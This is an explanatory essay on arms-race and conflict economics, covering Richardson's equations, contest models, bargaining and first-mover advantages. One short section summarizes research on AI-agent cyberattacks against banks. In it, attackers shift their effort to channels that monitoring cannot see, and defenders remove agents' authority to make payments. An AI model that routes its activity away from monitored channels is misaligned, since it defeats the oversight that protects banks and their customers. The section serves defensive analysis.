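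Richardson knew the case was not typical. He found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

### What later tests found

Steadily accelerating budgets are weak evidence that two nations are reacting to each other. The economist Ron Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that spending can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from arms makers, or because both countries are responding to a third. Some critics reject the idea of action and reaction altogether and explain arms programs by each country's internal politics.

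The equations are also hard to refute, because they do not specify whether x is spending, warships or warheads, or how long a reaction takes. If an economist finds no reaction in the data, the reason may be a poor choice of measure, and an economist who expects a reaction can keep changing the measure until one appears. An estimate of the drag a is hard to interpret too, because it may reflect the burden of cost, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country moves toward a target.

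With these reservations, Smith reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of Richardson's kind. The best case in one of these surveys, Dunne and Smith's *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), was India and Pakistan, whose spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted a stable pattern of action and reaction fairly well. The pattern seemed to break down after 1997, around the time both countries became nuclear powers. If the coefficients change whenever the weapons do, estimates from past races are of little use in predicting the next one.

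Even for India and Pakistan, the Carnegie Endowment (2012) found no agreement among the statistical studies. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) found a long-run link between the two countries' military budgets, but noted that earlier work had found few clear arms races anywhere, with particularly poor results for Greece and Turkey.

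Studies that pool many countries find stronger reactions. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Military expenditure*, used global data for 1960 to 1999 and estimated that when one country raises its spending, it and its neighbor react to each other until both have raised spending by more than twice the initial increase. In the example with a = b = 1, this would require a k of at least about 0.78, which is a strong reaction but still lets the race settle. However, neighbors may also raise spending together because they face the same danger, and this is hard to distinguish from a reaction.

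Richardson also thought an unstable arms race could lead to war. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, examined 161 countries over 75 years and found no increase in the risk of conflict in the first few years after a country raised its spending. Ten years after a 12 percent rise in spending, the risk was lower by about 2 percent of its average level. Countries that expect a war tend to arm first, which should make arming look more dangerous than it is, so the lack of a short-run increase is fairly persuasive.

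The average combines democracies, where the same rise in spending went with a 3.6 percent lower risk of conflict, and autocracies, where it went with a 0.8 percent higher risk. Most of the conflicts in the data were civil wars. The results therefore count against the idea that arming usually leads to war, but a rare runaway race between two great powers could easily have little effect on such an average.

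### Nations that stop to think

Economists' main objection to the model is that nobody in it chooses anything. Richardson acknowledged this, saying his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think." A farmer who followed them with k = 1.1 would add weapons regardless of what the granary was worth. Starting with no weapons, he would spend all of his 100 hours on arms after 24 seasons.

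An optimizing farmer behaves differently, as the table shows. The second column gives the arms level (ky + g)/a that Richardson's first nation moves toward. The third gives the farmer's best reply in the contest over a granary of 100 sacks, and the fourth gives the best reply in the fight over both farmers' harvests, with m = 1 and 100 hours for each farmer. Both replies follow from the conditions that Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive for their two basic models.

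| Rival's arms | Richardson's target (k = 1.1, a = g = 1) | Best reply over the granary | Best reply over the harvests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.4 | 16 | 24 |
| 25 | 28.5 | 25 | 46 |
| 50 | 56 | 21 | 50 |
| 100 | 111 | 0 | 41 |

Richardson's target rises in a straight line forever. Both best replies eventually fall, because a very large force is not worth matching.

Both best-reply curves peak at the equilibrium, which is 25 for the granary and 50 for the harvests. The slope at a peak is zero, so a small increase by one farmer produces almost no reply from the other. The simple contests therefore settle, because they meet Richardson's condition ab > kl, which requires the slopes of the two reaction lines, k/a and l/b, to multiply to less than one. The slope is zero at equal arms for any value of m, but above m = 2 the granary contest has no equilibrium at equal arms.

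The approach to that equilibrium can still look like a runaway race. Suppose both farmers start with 0.1 units of arms in the granary contest, and every season each chooses the best reply to what the other had the season before. Each farmer's arms rise to 3.1, 14.4, 23.6 and then 25.0, where they stay. Anyone who saw only the first two increases would conclude that the race was accelerating. Five years of budgets from before 1914 are likewise too few to rule out that the arms race of that period was approaching an equilibrium.

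So optimizing rivals with a fixed prize and similar stakes should not arm without limit. They can still escalate if the prize grows, or if the winner of one round can use its gains in the next. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time may also arm less than in these one-season replies.

The objection is weaker in the short run, because governments often follow rules of thumb. Britain's naval standard, for example, was close to a reaction coefficient written into policy. Such a rule can drive an arms race for years before anyone reconsiders it.

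### Can Richardson's equations come from optimizing?

The economist Michael Intriligator showed in 1975 that they can. He derived equations of Richardson's type from the strategies of two countries that plan for a nuclear war. A simplified example gives the idea. Suppose a country wants 100 of its missiles to survive a surprise attack, so that it can always retaliate, and each enemy missile can destroy a fraction f of one of its own. It then needs 100 + fy missiles. If it closes a fraction a of the gap each year,

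dx/dt = a(100 + fy − x)

This is Richardson's equation with k = af and g = 100a. The reaction to the rival's arms now follows from a goal, the grievance term represents the need for a minimum deterrent, and a measures how quickly a side builds arms rather than how much cost restrains it.

If both countries reason this way, each ends up with 100/(1 − f) missiles, which is 200 at f = 0.5 and 1,000 at f = 0.9. If one missile can destroy more than one of the enemy's, for example because it carries several accurate warheads, f is above 1 and the race has no limit, even though each country wants only 100 surviving missiles.

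Disarmament can be dangerous in this example. At f = 0.5, if two countries have 200 missiles each, either would have 100 left after an attack by the other. If both cut to 100, the attacked country would have only 50 left, and a first strike would become more tempting.

Intriligator worked on these questions for decades with Dagobert Brito. *Arms races and proliferation* (Brito and Intriligator, 1995) examines both arms races and the spread of weapons to more countries. In 1999 they asked whether new military technology had made Richardson's approach obsolete. His equations assume that returns to arms are constant or diminishing, but some newer technologies have increasing returns.

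With increasing returns, an arms race can settle at more than one level. Suppose each side wants 10 units of arms if its rival has fewer than 30, and 60 units otherwise. The two can settle at 10 each or at 60 each. If an arms control treaty brought both below 30, it would then hold without enforcement, because neither side would want to rearm. Brito and Intriligator also expected increasing returns to strengthen the already dominant side and push the others toward different methods, such as terrorism.

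### Attackers and defenders with AI

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026), applies this tradition to cyberattacks on banks. The attacker and the defender both use AI agents, and each side's capabilities change in response to the other's. Monitoring becomes less effective as attackers improve, so a bank that relies on it has to keep catching up. A bank can instead remove a dangerous permission, such as an AI agent's authority to send large, irreversible payments. That protection holds however capable the attacker becomes. In Richardson's terms, a bank that removes the permission has a lower reaction coefficient, because it needs to respond less when the attacker gets stronger.

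Nagaraj and Lee also consider an attacker who reasons about where to attack. When a bank monitors some channels more closely, this attacker moves to channels the bank cannot see. In one calculation, the share of the attacker's effort going to unseen channels rises from 14 percent to almost 100 percent as the bank spends more on monitoring. A fixed reaction coefficient does not capture this shift because it describes how much the attacker spends, not where. All of their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting the model to real data for future work.

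*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) starts from a contest success function instead. It uses the ratio of the insecurity that one more unit of the attacker's AI adds for a defender to the insecurity that one more unit of defensive AI removes. This ratio can shift during the race because the attacker's AI also makes existing defensive AI less effective. That effect is absent when the defender has no AI, so a ratio calculated at the start can be too favorable to defense.

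## Why do armed rivals settle instead of fighting, and does settling reduce arming?

Rivals can arm heavily without ever fighting. For example, one farmer might see another's weapons and hand over some grain. The basic contest equations are the same whether each rival gets a chance of winning everything or a guaranteed share, so they predict how much rivals arm but not whether they fight.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas separate the decision to arm from the decision to fight by giving each season two stages. Both farmers first choose their arms. They then see each other's weapons and negotiate over the harvest. They share it if both agree on a division, but if either refuses, they fight and the winner takes everything. No outsider has to enforce the deal, because each farmer can still fight if the other breaks it.

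### Reasons to settle

Fighting usually destroys part of what the rivals are fighting over. Suppose two farmers have each spent 50 hours on arms and have harvested 100 sacks between them, and a fight would burn half the sacks. Each farmer has an even chance of winning the remaining 50, or 25 on average. Any division that gives each farmer more than 25 sacks is better for both than a fight.

Let s be the fraction of output that a fight would leave. (This s is unrelated to the one in the difference form.) If they fight, side 1 can expect s × p1 of the output and side 2 s × p2. These add up to s, so peace saves the remaining 1 − s, and the two sides can bargain over who gets it.

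Farmers who dislike risk have a reason to settle even if a fight would destroy nothing. If a farmer values grain by its square root, a 50% chance of winning 100 sacks is worth the same to him as a certain 25. But farmers with bounded goals may still prefer to fight. If each needs 80 sacks, for example, no division of 100 sacks gives both enough.

These calculations assume both sides know the odds. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no formal work on whether risk aversion still makes rivals more willing to negotiate when they are uncertain about several things at once.

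A fight can also leave the winner with more land than he can work properly. Suppose the farmers contest 100 acres, each has 50 hours left for farm work, and a farm's output is √(acres × hours). With 50 acres each, they grow 50 sacks each. If one wins all the land, he grows only 71 sacks and the loser grows nothing. With even odds, each can therefore expect about 35 sacks from a fight, even though it destroys nothing. The winner could avoid this loss by hiring the loser, since 100 acres and 100 hours again yield 100 sacks. This reason to settle is therefore strongest when the defeated people flee, because the winner can't hire them.

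### Does a settlement save on arms?

If risk-neutral farmers expect to divide the harvest according to their chances of winning, they arm as heavily as if they expected to fight. How destructive a fight would be doesn't change how much they arm either. A farmer who expects a fight to burn half the harvest expects to gain half as much from another hour spent on arms, but he also gives up half as much by not farming for that hour.

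Each side therefore puts m/(m + 1) of its resources into arms in both cases, or 50 hours each at m = 1. By settling, the farmers save the 50 sacks that a fight would have burned, but not the 100 sacks they gave up growing in order to arm.

They arm less if they split the surplus, which means that each side gets what it could expect from a fight plus half of what peace saves. Suppose the first farmer has a 60 percent chance of winning, the harvest is 100 sacks and a fight would burn half. Fighting is worth 30 sacks to him and 20 to his neighbor. Peace saves 50 sacks, so each gets 25 more, and they divide the harvest 55 to 45 instead of 60 to 40. Side 1's share is

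s × p1 + (1 − s)/2

More arms increase only the first part. For two equal sides, one more unit of arms brings a gain of s × m × B / (4G) and costs half a unit of output. Total output B is 2(R − G), so setting the gain equal to the cost gives sm(R − G) = G, and therefore

G/R = sm/(1 + sm)

At m = 1 and s = 0.5, arms fall from half of all resources to a third. The table shows other values of s, still with m = 1, for two farmers with 100 hours each.

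| Output left by a fight (s) | Arms if they fight or divide by the odds | Arms if they split the surplus | Sacks each expects: fight | Sacks each gets: divide by the odds | Sacks each gets: split the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 47 | 45 | 50 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 17 | 10 | 50 | 83 |

When the farmers split the surplus, they are better off the more destructive a fight would be, because arms then matter less in the bargaining. But this holds only if they never fight. If a fight broke out by mistake, 95 of their 105 sacks would be left at s = 0.9, but only 33 of 167 at s = 0.2.

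Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that when both sides are risk-neutral and can divide output freely, all the standard symmetric theories of bargaining lead them to split the surplus, even though the better-armed side would rather divide by the odds of winning. The same rule can also arise when the two sides take turns making offers. The saving in arms therefore requires both sides to be equally good at bargaining, but not goodwill.

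When resources complement each other, the bargaining theories no longer give the same result. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a comparison of three rules by Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, which found that rivals arm more when the division depends more on what each could get by fighting. Splitting the surplus led to the most arming, and an equal-sacrifice rule, under which both sides give up the same amount from the most they could hope to get, led to the least. A shared norm against threats could therefore save resources even where nobody enforces it.

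A norm has limits because either side can still refuse to negotiate. If the farmers agree to split the harvest equally and not to arm, either could still make a few weapons and seize almost everything that survived a fight. When the whole harvest can be seized, the agreement is safe from such an attack only if a fight would destroy at least half the harvest.

### Why rivals sometimes fail to agree

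The usual explanation for war between rational rivals is that each knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does. Neither can believe what the other says, because each can get a better deal by seeming tougher than it is. Brito and Intriligator showed in 1985 that war can then be a costly way to prove one's strength.

Uncertainty can prevent a lasting settlement even when both sides have the same information. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, studied a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources before either side knows how strong the rebels will be. Both sides then learn the rebels' strength, and either can reject the division and fight. An offer large enough to satisfy strong rebels may tempt the government to attack if the rebels turn out to be weak.

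An offer can rule out war in every case only if the government's highest and lowest possible chances of winning differ by no more than (1 − s)/s, where s is the share of resources that survives a war. If war destroys a fifth of the resources, the limit is 25 percentage points. Taylor found that as uncertainty grows, the government offers the rebels more up to a point, then offers less and accepts some risk of war.

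### How a longer future can lead to war

Rivals can choose war even when they know everything about each other. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that a permanent advantage over an opponent can be worth more than the immediate benefits of settling, a possibility the political scientist James Fearon had raised in 1995. This happens when rivals can agree on how to divide what they have today but cannot commit to limiting their arms in future.

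Suppose the ownerless granary fills with 100 sacks in each of two seasons. The winner of a fight in the first season eliminates his rival and needs no arms in the second. Let m = 1, and suppose a fight would destroy a tenth of the grain in each season.

If the farmers settle in the first season, they also settle in the second, because there is no later season to fight for. In the second season, each spends 22.5 sacks' worth of hours on arms and gets half the grain, for a net gain of 27.5 sacks. Adding the 50 sacks from the first season gives each farmer 77.5. If they fight in the first season, each has an even chance of getting 90 sacks in each season, which averages 90 sacks in total. They have already spent the hours on first-season arms either way, so they compare 90 sacks with 77.5 and both prefer to fight.

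Let λ (lambda) be the value today of a sack next season. If λ is 0.5, for example, a farmer would trade two sacks next season for one now. Equal rivals prefer war if

s > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2)

The table shows the smallest fraction of the grain that a fight must destroy for the farmers to prefer peace.

| Value of next season's sack (λ) | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 14% |
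| 1 | 11% | 20% |

More patient rivals are more willing to fight because they care more about avoiding the need to arm next season. Rivals are also more willing to fight when conflict is more decisive, because maintaining an armed peace then takes more resources.

A longer future can also increase arming without causing a war. If a fight would destroy 30 percent of the grain, the farmers settle in both seasons. Each would spend 17.5 on arms if they had only one season to bargain over. With two equally valued seasons, each can threaten to take both seasons' grain. If they split the surplus based on those threats, each spends 35 in the first season.

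### When patience keeps the peace

Social scientists more often conclude the opposite, that people cooperate more easily when they expect to keep dealing with each other. The best-known source of this idea is Robert Axelrod's work from 1984. To illustrate it with the granary, suppose the granary fills every season without end, m is 1, the farmers divide the grain by the odds, and neither can eliminate the other. If they agree to spend only 5 each on arms, each nets 45 per season.

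A farmer who breaks the agreement can spend 17 sacks on arms and gain 60 that season, 15 more than if he had kept it. But if his neighbor responds by returning to the usual 25 sacks on arms for good, he has to do the same, and each gains only 25 in every later season, 20 less than under the agreement. He gains nothing overall by breaking the agreement if a sack next season is worth at least 0.43 of a sack now. If it is worth at least two thirds, the farmers can keep an agreement to have almost no arms.

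A victim can retaliate only if he survives. This is the main difference from the two-season example, in which the farmer who wins the first fight has nobody left to punish him. Patience makes rivals more cautious if they will meet again after a fight, but more aggressive if one fight can end the rivalry for good.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms also affect how they resolve other disputes. States that care enough about the future can limit their military competition, but they still need enough arms to deter an attack.

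In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) also modeled two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack, with no final period. He found conditions under which neither attacks. In the peaceful equilibrium he analyzed, each state has enough arms to make an attack unattractive. The states respond only to their current situation, so this peace, unlike the farmers' agreement, does not depend on punishing past behavior.

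Such a peace may require heavy arming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite Powell's finding that a longer future can increase arming. This is probably because an attacker has to build up only once but keeps what he wins, so deterring a patient attacker takes more arms. Powell's result therefore shows that peace is possible between rivals with an endless future, but not that patience reduces the arms needed to keep it.

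The case for war depends heavily on how final a victory is. In *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015) assume that the winner of a civil conflict controls the contested land forever, an assumption they acknowledge is "not innocuous." If the loser could start another fight, having to arm against him again could remove any advantage of war over settlement.

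In the two-season example with m = 1 and λ = 1, the rivals kept the peace only if a fight would destroy at least 20 percent of the grain. If the loser recovers by the second season half the time, 12 percent is enough. If he always recovers, any destruction at all is enough.

How long the damage lasts also matters. If a fight reduces only the first season's grain and the loser never recovers, the fight would have to destroy a third of that grain for the rivals to keep the peace. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assumed this kind of temporary damage and noted that it favors war in their analysis.

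Peace can fail even when both sides would be better off settling. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, open conflict is always an equilibrium, because a side that expects its rival to fight gains nothing by offering to talk. Settlement is an equilibrium only if neither side would gain by secretly preparing for war and then refusing to settle.

### If heavier weapons do more damage

In most of these models, war destroys the same fraction of output however heavily the two sides are armed. Smith, Houser and colleagues object in *The Costs of Conflict* that a fight with fists would then do as much damage as a fight with tanks and missiles. They credit Chang and Luo (2013) with an earlier model in which destruction grows with arms.

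Suppose two rivals contest a resource worth Y in each of n rounds and together spend A on arms. If they settle, they must maintain those arms in every round. If they fight, they pay for them once, but a fraction D of the resource is gone for good. They do better to settle if

D × n × Y > (n − 1) × A

When D is fixed, heavier arms make war more likely because an armed peace uses more resources. If D grows in proportion to arms, so that D = cA, then A cancels out and the condition becomes c × n × Y > n − 1. Heavier arms then increase the resources lost to armed peace and to war in the same proportion, so they no longer make war more likely. A longer future, with more rounds, still makes war more likely despite this objection.

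Destruction of this kind can also restrain arming when rivals split the surplus. Suppose every hour either farmer spends on arms adds half a percentage point to the share of the harvest that a fight would destroy. At m = 1, each farmer then spends 38 hours on arms instead of the 50 they would spend if fighting destroyed nothing. As they arm, fighting becomes worse for both, and their weapons have less effect on the bargain.

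Smith and colleagues tested their argument on 108 students, building on an earlier experiment about time horizons. Pairs competed for a prize worth 100 experimental dollars per round, for four rounds on average. Each student first bought up to five units of arms and then chose whether to share the prize or fight for it. A fight destroyed a fixed $10 of the prize in one version of the experiment, and $10 for every unit of arms the pair had bought in the other.

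With arms at $10 a unit, students chose to fight 72 percent of the time when destruction was fixed and 37.5 percent of the time when it depended on arms. Raising the price to $30 hardly changed the first rate but increased the second to 55 percent. The model predicts this increase because expensive arms make an armed peace harder to afford. However, the experimenters rounded any losses up to zero, which may have encouraged students to gamble when arms were expensive.

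The two versions also differed in how much a fight destroyed. Students in the second version bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed around $60 of the prize instead of $10. That larger loss alone may explain why they cooperated more, and a fixed loss of $60 might have had much the same effect.

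## What happens when one rival has much more at stake than the other?

The farmers who fought over the granary usually valued the grain equally. Now suppose the winner takes all 100 sacks, but the second farmer can use only ten before the rest spoil, so his stake is 10 sacks and the first farmer's is 100. Each farmer still gives up one sack from his own field for every hour he spends arming.

A contestant can also have a low stake because it has better uses for its resources. If the second farmer could use all 100 sacks but could also grow ten an hour, the granary would be worth only ten hours of his work. A contestant's effective stake is the value of winning divided by what a unit of its resources is worth to it in other uses.

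Let V be the value of winning and c the cost of one unit of arms. The contestant's average gain is p × V − c × G. Dividing it by c gives p × V/c − G, and dividing a payoff by a positive constant doesn't change which choice is best, so only the ratio V/c matters. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) use the same step in *The all-pay auction with complete information* to treat a more able contestant as one who values the prize more. A small prize can also be a large stake for someone whose spare hours have almost no other use, because c is then low.

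### Unequal stakes in the ratio form

Let the stakes be V1 and V2, with m = 1. Each side stops arming when one more unit of arms would gain it exactly one unit:

V1 × G2 / (G1 + G2)² = 1

V2 × G1 / (G1 + G2)² = 1

So V1 × G2 = V2 × G1, which means that the two sides arm in proportion to their stakes. Side 1 therefore wins with probability

p1 = V1 / (V1 + V2)

Substituting G2 = G1 × V2/V1 into the first condition gives

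G1 = V1²V2 / (V1 + V2)²

and side 2 spends V1V2² / (V1 + V2)². With stakes of 100 and 10, the first farmer spends 8.3 and the second 0.8, and the second wins 9 percent of the time. Each spends about 8 percent of his own stake, compared with 25 percent when the stakes are equal.

Economists call the side more likely to win the favorite and the other the underdog. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that both sides spend more when the underdog's stake rises. When the favorite's stake rises, the favorite spends more but the underdog spends less, which is known as discouragement. For example, raising the first farmer's stake from 100 to 1,000 increases his spending only from 8.3 to 9.8, but cuts the second farmer's from 0.8 to 0.1.

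With two rivals and m = 1, the underdog always spends something, but a third rival may spend nothing. Under the participation condition in Corchón's survey, a third rival takes part only if his stake exceeds what the other two already spend in total. Two farmers with stakes of 100 spend 50 between them, so a third with a stake of 40 stays out.

### Unequal stakes when the highest spender wins

In the all-pay auction, the second farmer never spends more than 10, because the granary is worth only 10 to him. The first farmer can therefore guarantee a win by spending slightly more than 10, so his expected gain is at least 90.

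Both farmers choose their spending at random in equilibrium. Let F1(x) be the probability that the first spends less than x, and F2(x) the same for the second. As with equal stakes, the second farmer must gain zero on average from every amount he might choose:

10 × F1(x) − x = 0

The first farmer must likewise gain 90 from every amount he might choose:

100 × F2(x) − x = 90

The first equation means that the favorite is equally likely to spend any amount up to 10, so he spends 5 on average. The second gives F2(x) = (90 + x)/100, which is 0.9 at x = 0, so the underdog spends nothing 90 percent of the time. Otherwise he too is equally likely to spend any amount up to 10, which brings his average over all contests to 0.5. He wins 5 percent of the time and expects to gain nothing.

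The table compares the two kinds of contest. It lists the favorite first in each pair.

| Stakes | Spending, ratio form (m = 1) | Underdog wins | Average spending, all-pay auction | Underdog wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | 50% | 50 and 50 | 50% |
| 100 and 50 | 22.2 and 11.1 | 33% | 25 and 12.5 | 25% |
| 100 and 10 | 8.3 and 0.8 | 9% | 5 and 0.5 | 5% |
| 1,000 and 10 | 9.8 and 0.1 | 1% | 5 and 0.05 | 0.5% |

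### Why lopsided stakes reduce spending

In the ratio form with m = 1, two sides with stakes V1 and V2 spend a total of V1V2/(V1 + V2), which is always less than the smaller stake. In the all-pay auction, they spend a total of between half the smaller stake and all of it. The smaller stake limits total spending because the side with less at stake will not spend more than it can win, and the other side has no reason to spend much more than it takes to beat a weak opponent.

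Arms also have less effect on a one-sided contest. In the ratio form with m = 1, each side spends its stake multiplied by p1 × p2. This product is 0.25 when the odds are even and 0.083 when one side has a 10 in 11 chance of winning.

Unequal stakes can raise or lower total spending, depending on what stays fixed and how the contest is decided. In the ratio form, if the stakes add up to 110, rivals with equal stakes spend 27.5 in total, while rivals with stakes of 100 and 10 spend 9.1. But if both stakes start at 10 and one rises to 100, total spending rises from 5 to 9.1, because the favorite increases its spending by more than the underdog cuts its own. In the all-pay auction, the same increase in one stake lowers total spending from 10 to 5.5.

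A less decisive contest, meaning a lower m, can lead the underdog to spend more. For other values of m, each side spends m × p1 × p2 times its stake, and the odds are the ratio of the stakes raised to the power m. At m = 0.5, the second farmer wins 24 percent of the time, and the two farmers spend 9.1 and 0.9, each slightly more than at m = 1. Rivals with equal stakes would spend half as much at m = 0.5 as at m = 1.

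A more decisive contest can make the rival with less at stake prefer to quit. An equilibrium with fixed spending exists up to a decisiveness of m = 2 when the stakes are equal, but only up to about m = 1.08 when they are 100 and 10.

An advantage of position can also make an uneven contest closer. Suppose the second farmer defends the granary with φ = 0.75, so he would win three times in four if both were equally armed. With m = 1, he now wins 23 percent of the time instead of 9. But the first farmer's spending rises from 8.3 to 17.8, and the second farmer's rises from 0.8 to 1.8. When the stakes are equal, the same advantage reduces spending because it makes the contest more one-sided.

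### Does the side with more at stake always do better?

Levine and Mattozzi (2021), in *Success in contests*, tested this prediction without assuming a particular contest success function. They measured success as the share of the prize's value a contestant expects to keep after paying for its effort. By this measure, the first farmer expects to keep 83 percent of his stake in the ratio form, and the second less than 1 percent. They proved that if effort costs both sides the same and the function treats them alike, the side that values the prize more has greater success, unless neither makes an effort.

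The result can fail if the two sides' costs differ in a less regular way. In one of their examples, the first contestant has a lower total cost than the second at any level of effort. His first unit of effort is free, but a second unit would cost him more than it costs his rival. He stops at the free unit, and the second contestant is certain to win. The outcome there depends on the cost of a little more effort, which an overall comparison of strength can miss.

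The favorite may even prefer a contest to an even split. Corchón shows that with m = 1, this happens when the favorite's stake is more than about 2.4 times the underdog's. The first farmer expects to gain 82.6 by arming, but 50 from an even chance at the granary without arms. The contest also usually gives the grain to the farmer who can use it, so the two farmers' expected gains add up to 82.7, compared with 55 if they tossed a coin.

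However, a group with much to lose may still be an underdog. Baye and colleagues consider firms that lobby for a monopoly and a consumer group that opposes them. The consumers have more at stake, because a monopoly costs them the firm's profit plus the value of the purchases they give up at the higher price. If the monopoly is worth 80 to a firm and costs consumers 100, an organized consumer group wins an all-pay auction against one firm 60 percent of the time. Total spending in this model is highest when only one firm lobbies.

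Now suppose a thousand consumers each lose 0.1 and decide separately how much to spend. With constant costs, they spend no more in total than one of them would alone, as with the farmers lobbying for a law. In the ratio form with m = 1, they would beat the firm about once in 800 contests. The outcome therefore depends on the stake of whoever decides on the spending, which can be far smaller than the group's total loss.

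### Moving first

So far, each farmer has chosen his arms without seeing the other's choice. If one chooses first and the other sees his choice, the first can arm partly to influence how much the other arms.

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favorite who commits first spends more than if both sides chose at the same time, while an underdog who commits first spends less. This is because, near the equilibrium, an underdog spends less when he faces more arms, so the favorite can discourage him by spending more. A favorite spends less when he faces fewer arms, so the underdog can lower the favorite's spending by cutting his own.

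With m = 1, side 2's best reply to G1 is √(V2 × G1) − G1. If side 1 moves first and expects this reply, its average gain is

V1 × √(G1/V2) − G1

which is highest at G1 = V1²/(4V2). But spending more than V2 is pointless, since side 2 already gives up at that level. A favorite with at least twice the underdog's stake therefore spends exactly V2 and keeps the underdog out.

| Stakes | Who moves first | Favorite spends | Underdog spends | Favorite's gain | Underdog's gain |
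|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 80 | Neither | 24.7 | 19.8 | 30.9 | 15.8 |
| 100 and 80 | Favorite | 31.3 | 18.8 | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| 100 and 80 | Underdog | 24 | 16 | 36 | 16 |
| 100 and 10 | Neither | 8.3 | 0.8 | 82.6 | 0.1 |
| 100 and 10 | Favorite | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 100 and 10 | Underdog | 4.75 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 0.25 |

Both farmers gain most when the underdog moves first. He commits to a small force, and the favorite responds with a smaller one than he otherwise would. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, a comment, first published in 1992, on Dixit's paper, Baik and Shogren (2008) point out that total spending rises if the favorite moves first and falls if the underdog does. When they let the rivals choose when to move, they found that the underdog goes first and the favorite waits. So a favorite overspends to discourage the underdog only when he cannot wait for the underdog to commit.

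Each side prefers moving first to moving simultaneously, but the favorite would rather move second than first. This challenges a common defense of simultaneous models, which holds that all rivals want to move first and so they all move at once.

In an experiment reported in *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) found that favorites who moved first did spend more than in the simultaneous equilibrium. Underdogs often but not always chose their best reply, and the subjects used up more of the prize overall.

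Possajennikov (2009) proved in *Commitment in symmetric contests* that, for a broad class of ratio contests, neither of two equal rivals gains by moving first. With more than two equal rivals, the one who moves first gains. For example, when three equal rivals compete for a prize of 100 with m = 1, the first to move spends 37.5 instead of 22.2 and raises his average gain from 11.1 to 12.5. The other two cut their spending to 18.8 each.

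### When nobody looks

A commitment works only if the other side sees it. Suppose the underdog promises to spend 0.25, and the favorite believes him and spends 4.75 without checking. The underdog could then secretly spend 2.1, win 31 percent of the time, and almost quadruple his gain.

*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) shows that even a tiny cost of observing the leader's move removes the advantage of moving first. In equilibrium, the follower can predict the leader's choice, so he has no reason to pay to observe it. Because he doesn't look, the leader's choice can't influence him, and both spend what they would if they moved simultaneously.

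The advantage survives if the follower can pay a small cost to see the result of the leader's effort rather than the effort itself. A long jumper may know how hard a rival will try but still has to see how far the rival jumps. In lobbying, rivals can find out what a firm spent on lobbyists, but they learn how well the money worked only when the legislature votes.

It may also survive if the follower can buy information of varying quality. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium in which a favorite who moves first randomizes his effort. The underdog then has a reason to pay for an imperfect signal of that effort, and the favorite does better than if the underdog could observe it perfectly for free. But if the favorite's effort is predictable, the result is again the same as in a simultaneous contest.

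### When arms shrink the prize

The prediction that the underdog moves first also assumes a fixed prize. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, found that it fails when the only cost of arming is lost output that the two sides would have fought over. Such a contest never has a unique equilibrium order in which one particular side moves first.

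The fisherman and the corn grower show why. Suppose each has 100 hours, m = 1 and their food is worth 2 × √(fish × corn). If they choose at the same time, each spends 50 hours on arms and expects food worth 50. If the fisherman moves first and spends only 40 hours on arms, the corn grower spends only 48, because the extra fish make his corn more valuable. The fisherman then expects food worth 51 and the corn grower 61. Each would therefore gain by moving first and arming less, but would gain more if the other did so.

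## How much would an agent with a bounded goal spend on defense?

A bounded goal can lead to almost no arming or to total arming, depending on the contest. An agent that needs very little seems to have little at stake, and the side with less at stake usually arms less. But the agent may own far more than its goal requires. It then has no use for the surplus except as arms, which makes its effective stake large.

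The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two agents each have 100 units of resources, m is 1, and either agent can contest their combined output. The bounded agent needs 10 units of output and gains nothing from more, while its rival's goal is unbounded.

Let G1 be the bounded agent's arms and G2 the rival's. Total output is 200 − G1 − G2, and the rival expects the fraction G2/(G1 + G2) of it, which comes to

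200 × G2/(G1 + G2) − G2

The rival stops arming when 200 × G1/(G1 + G2)² = 1, or

G1 + G2 = √(200 × G1)

This condition is the same whether the agents divide the output or the winner takes it all, because the rival cares only about the average. But the bounded agent's choice is very different in the two cases.

### If the two divide the output

The bounded agent's share of the output is 200 × G1/(G1 + G2) − G1. Under the rival's condition, the first term equals G1 + G2, so the share is simply G2. The bounded agent therefore gets its 10 units when the rival spends exactly 10 on arms. Putting G2 = 10 into the rival's condition gives

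(G1 + 10)² = 200 × G1

The solutions are 0.56 and 179.4, and the agent has only 100 units, so it spends 0.56. As a check, total output is then 189.4, and the bounded agent's 5.28 percent share of the arms gives it 10 units.

The rival ends up with 179.4 units although it produced only 90. The bounded agent loses nine tenths of what it made, but it had no use for the part it lost.

### If the winner takes everything

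Now the bounded agent gets more than it needs if it wins and nothing if it loses. More arms always raise its chance of winning. They also reduce output, but this doesn't matter to the agent as long as the winner still gets at least 10 units. It therefore spends all 100 units on arms.

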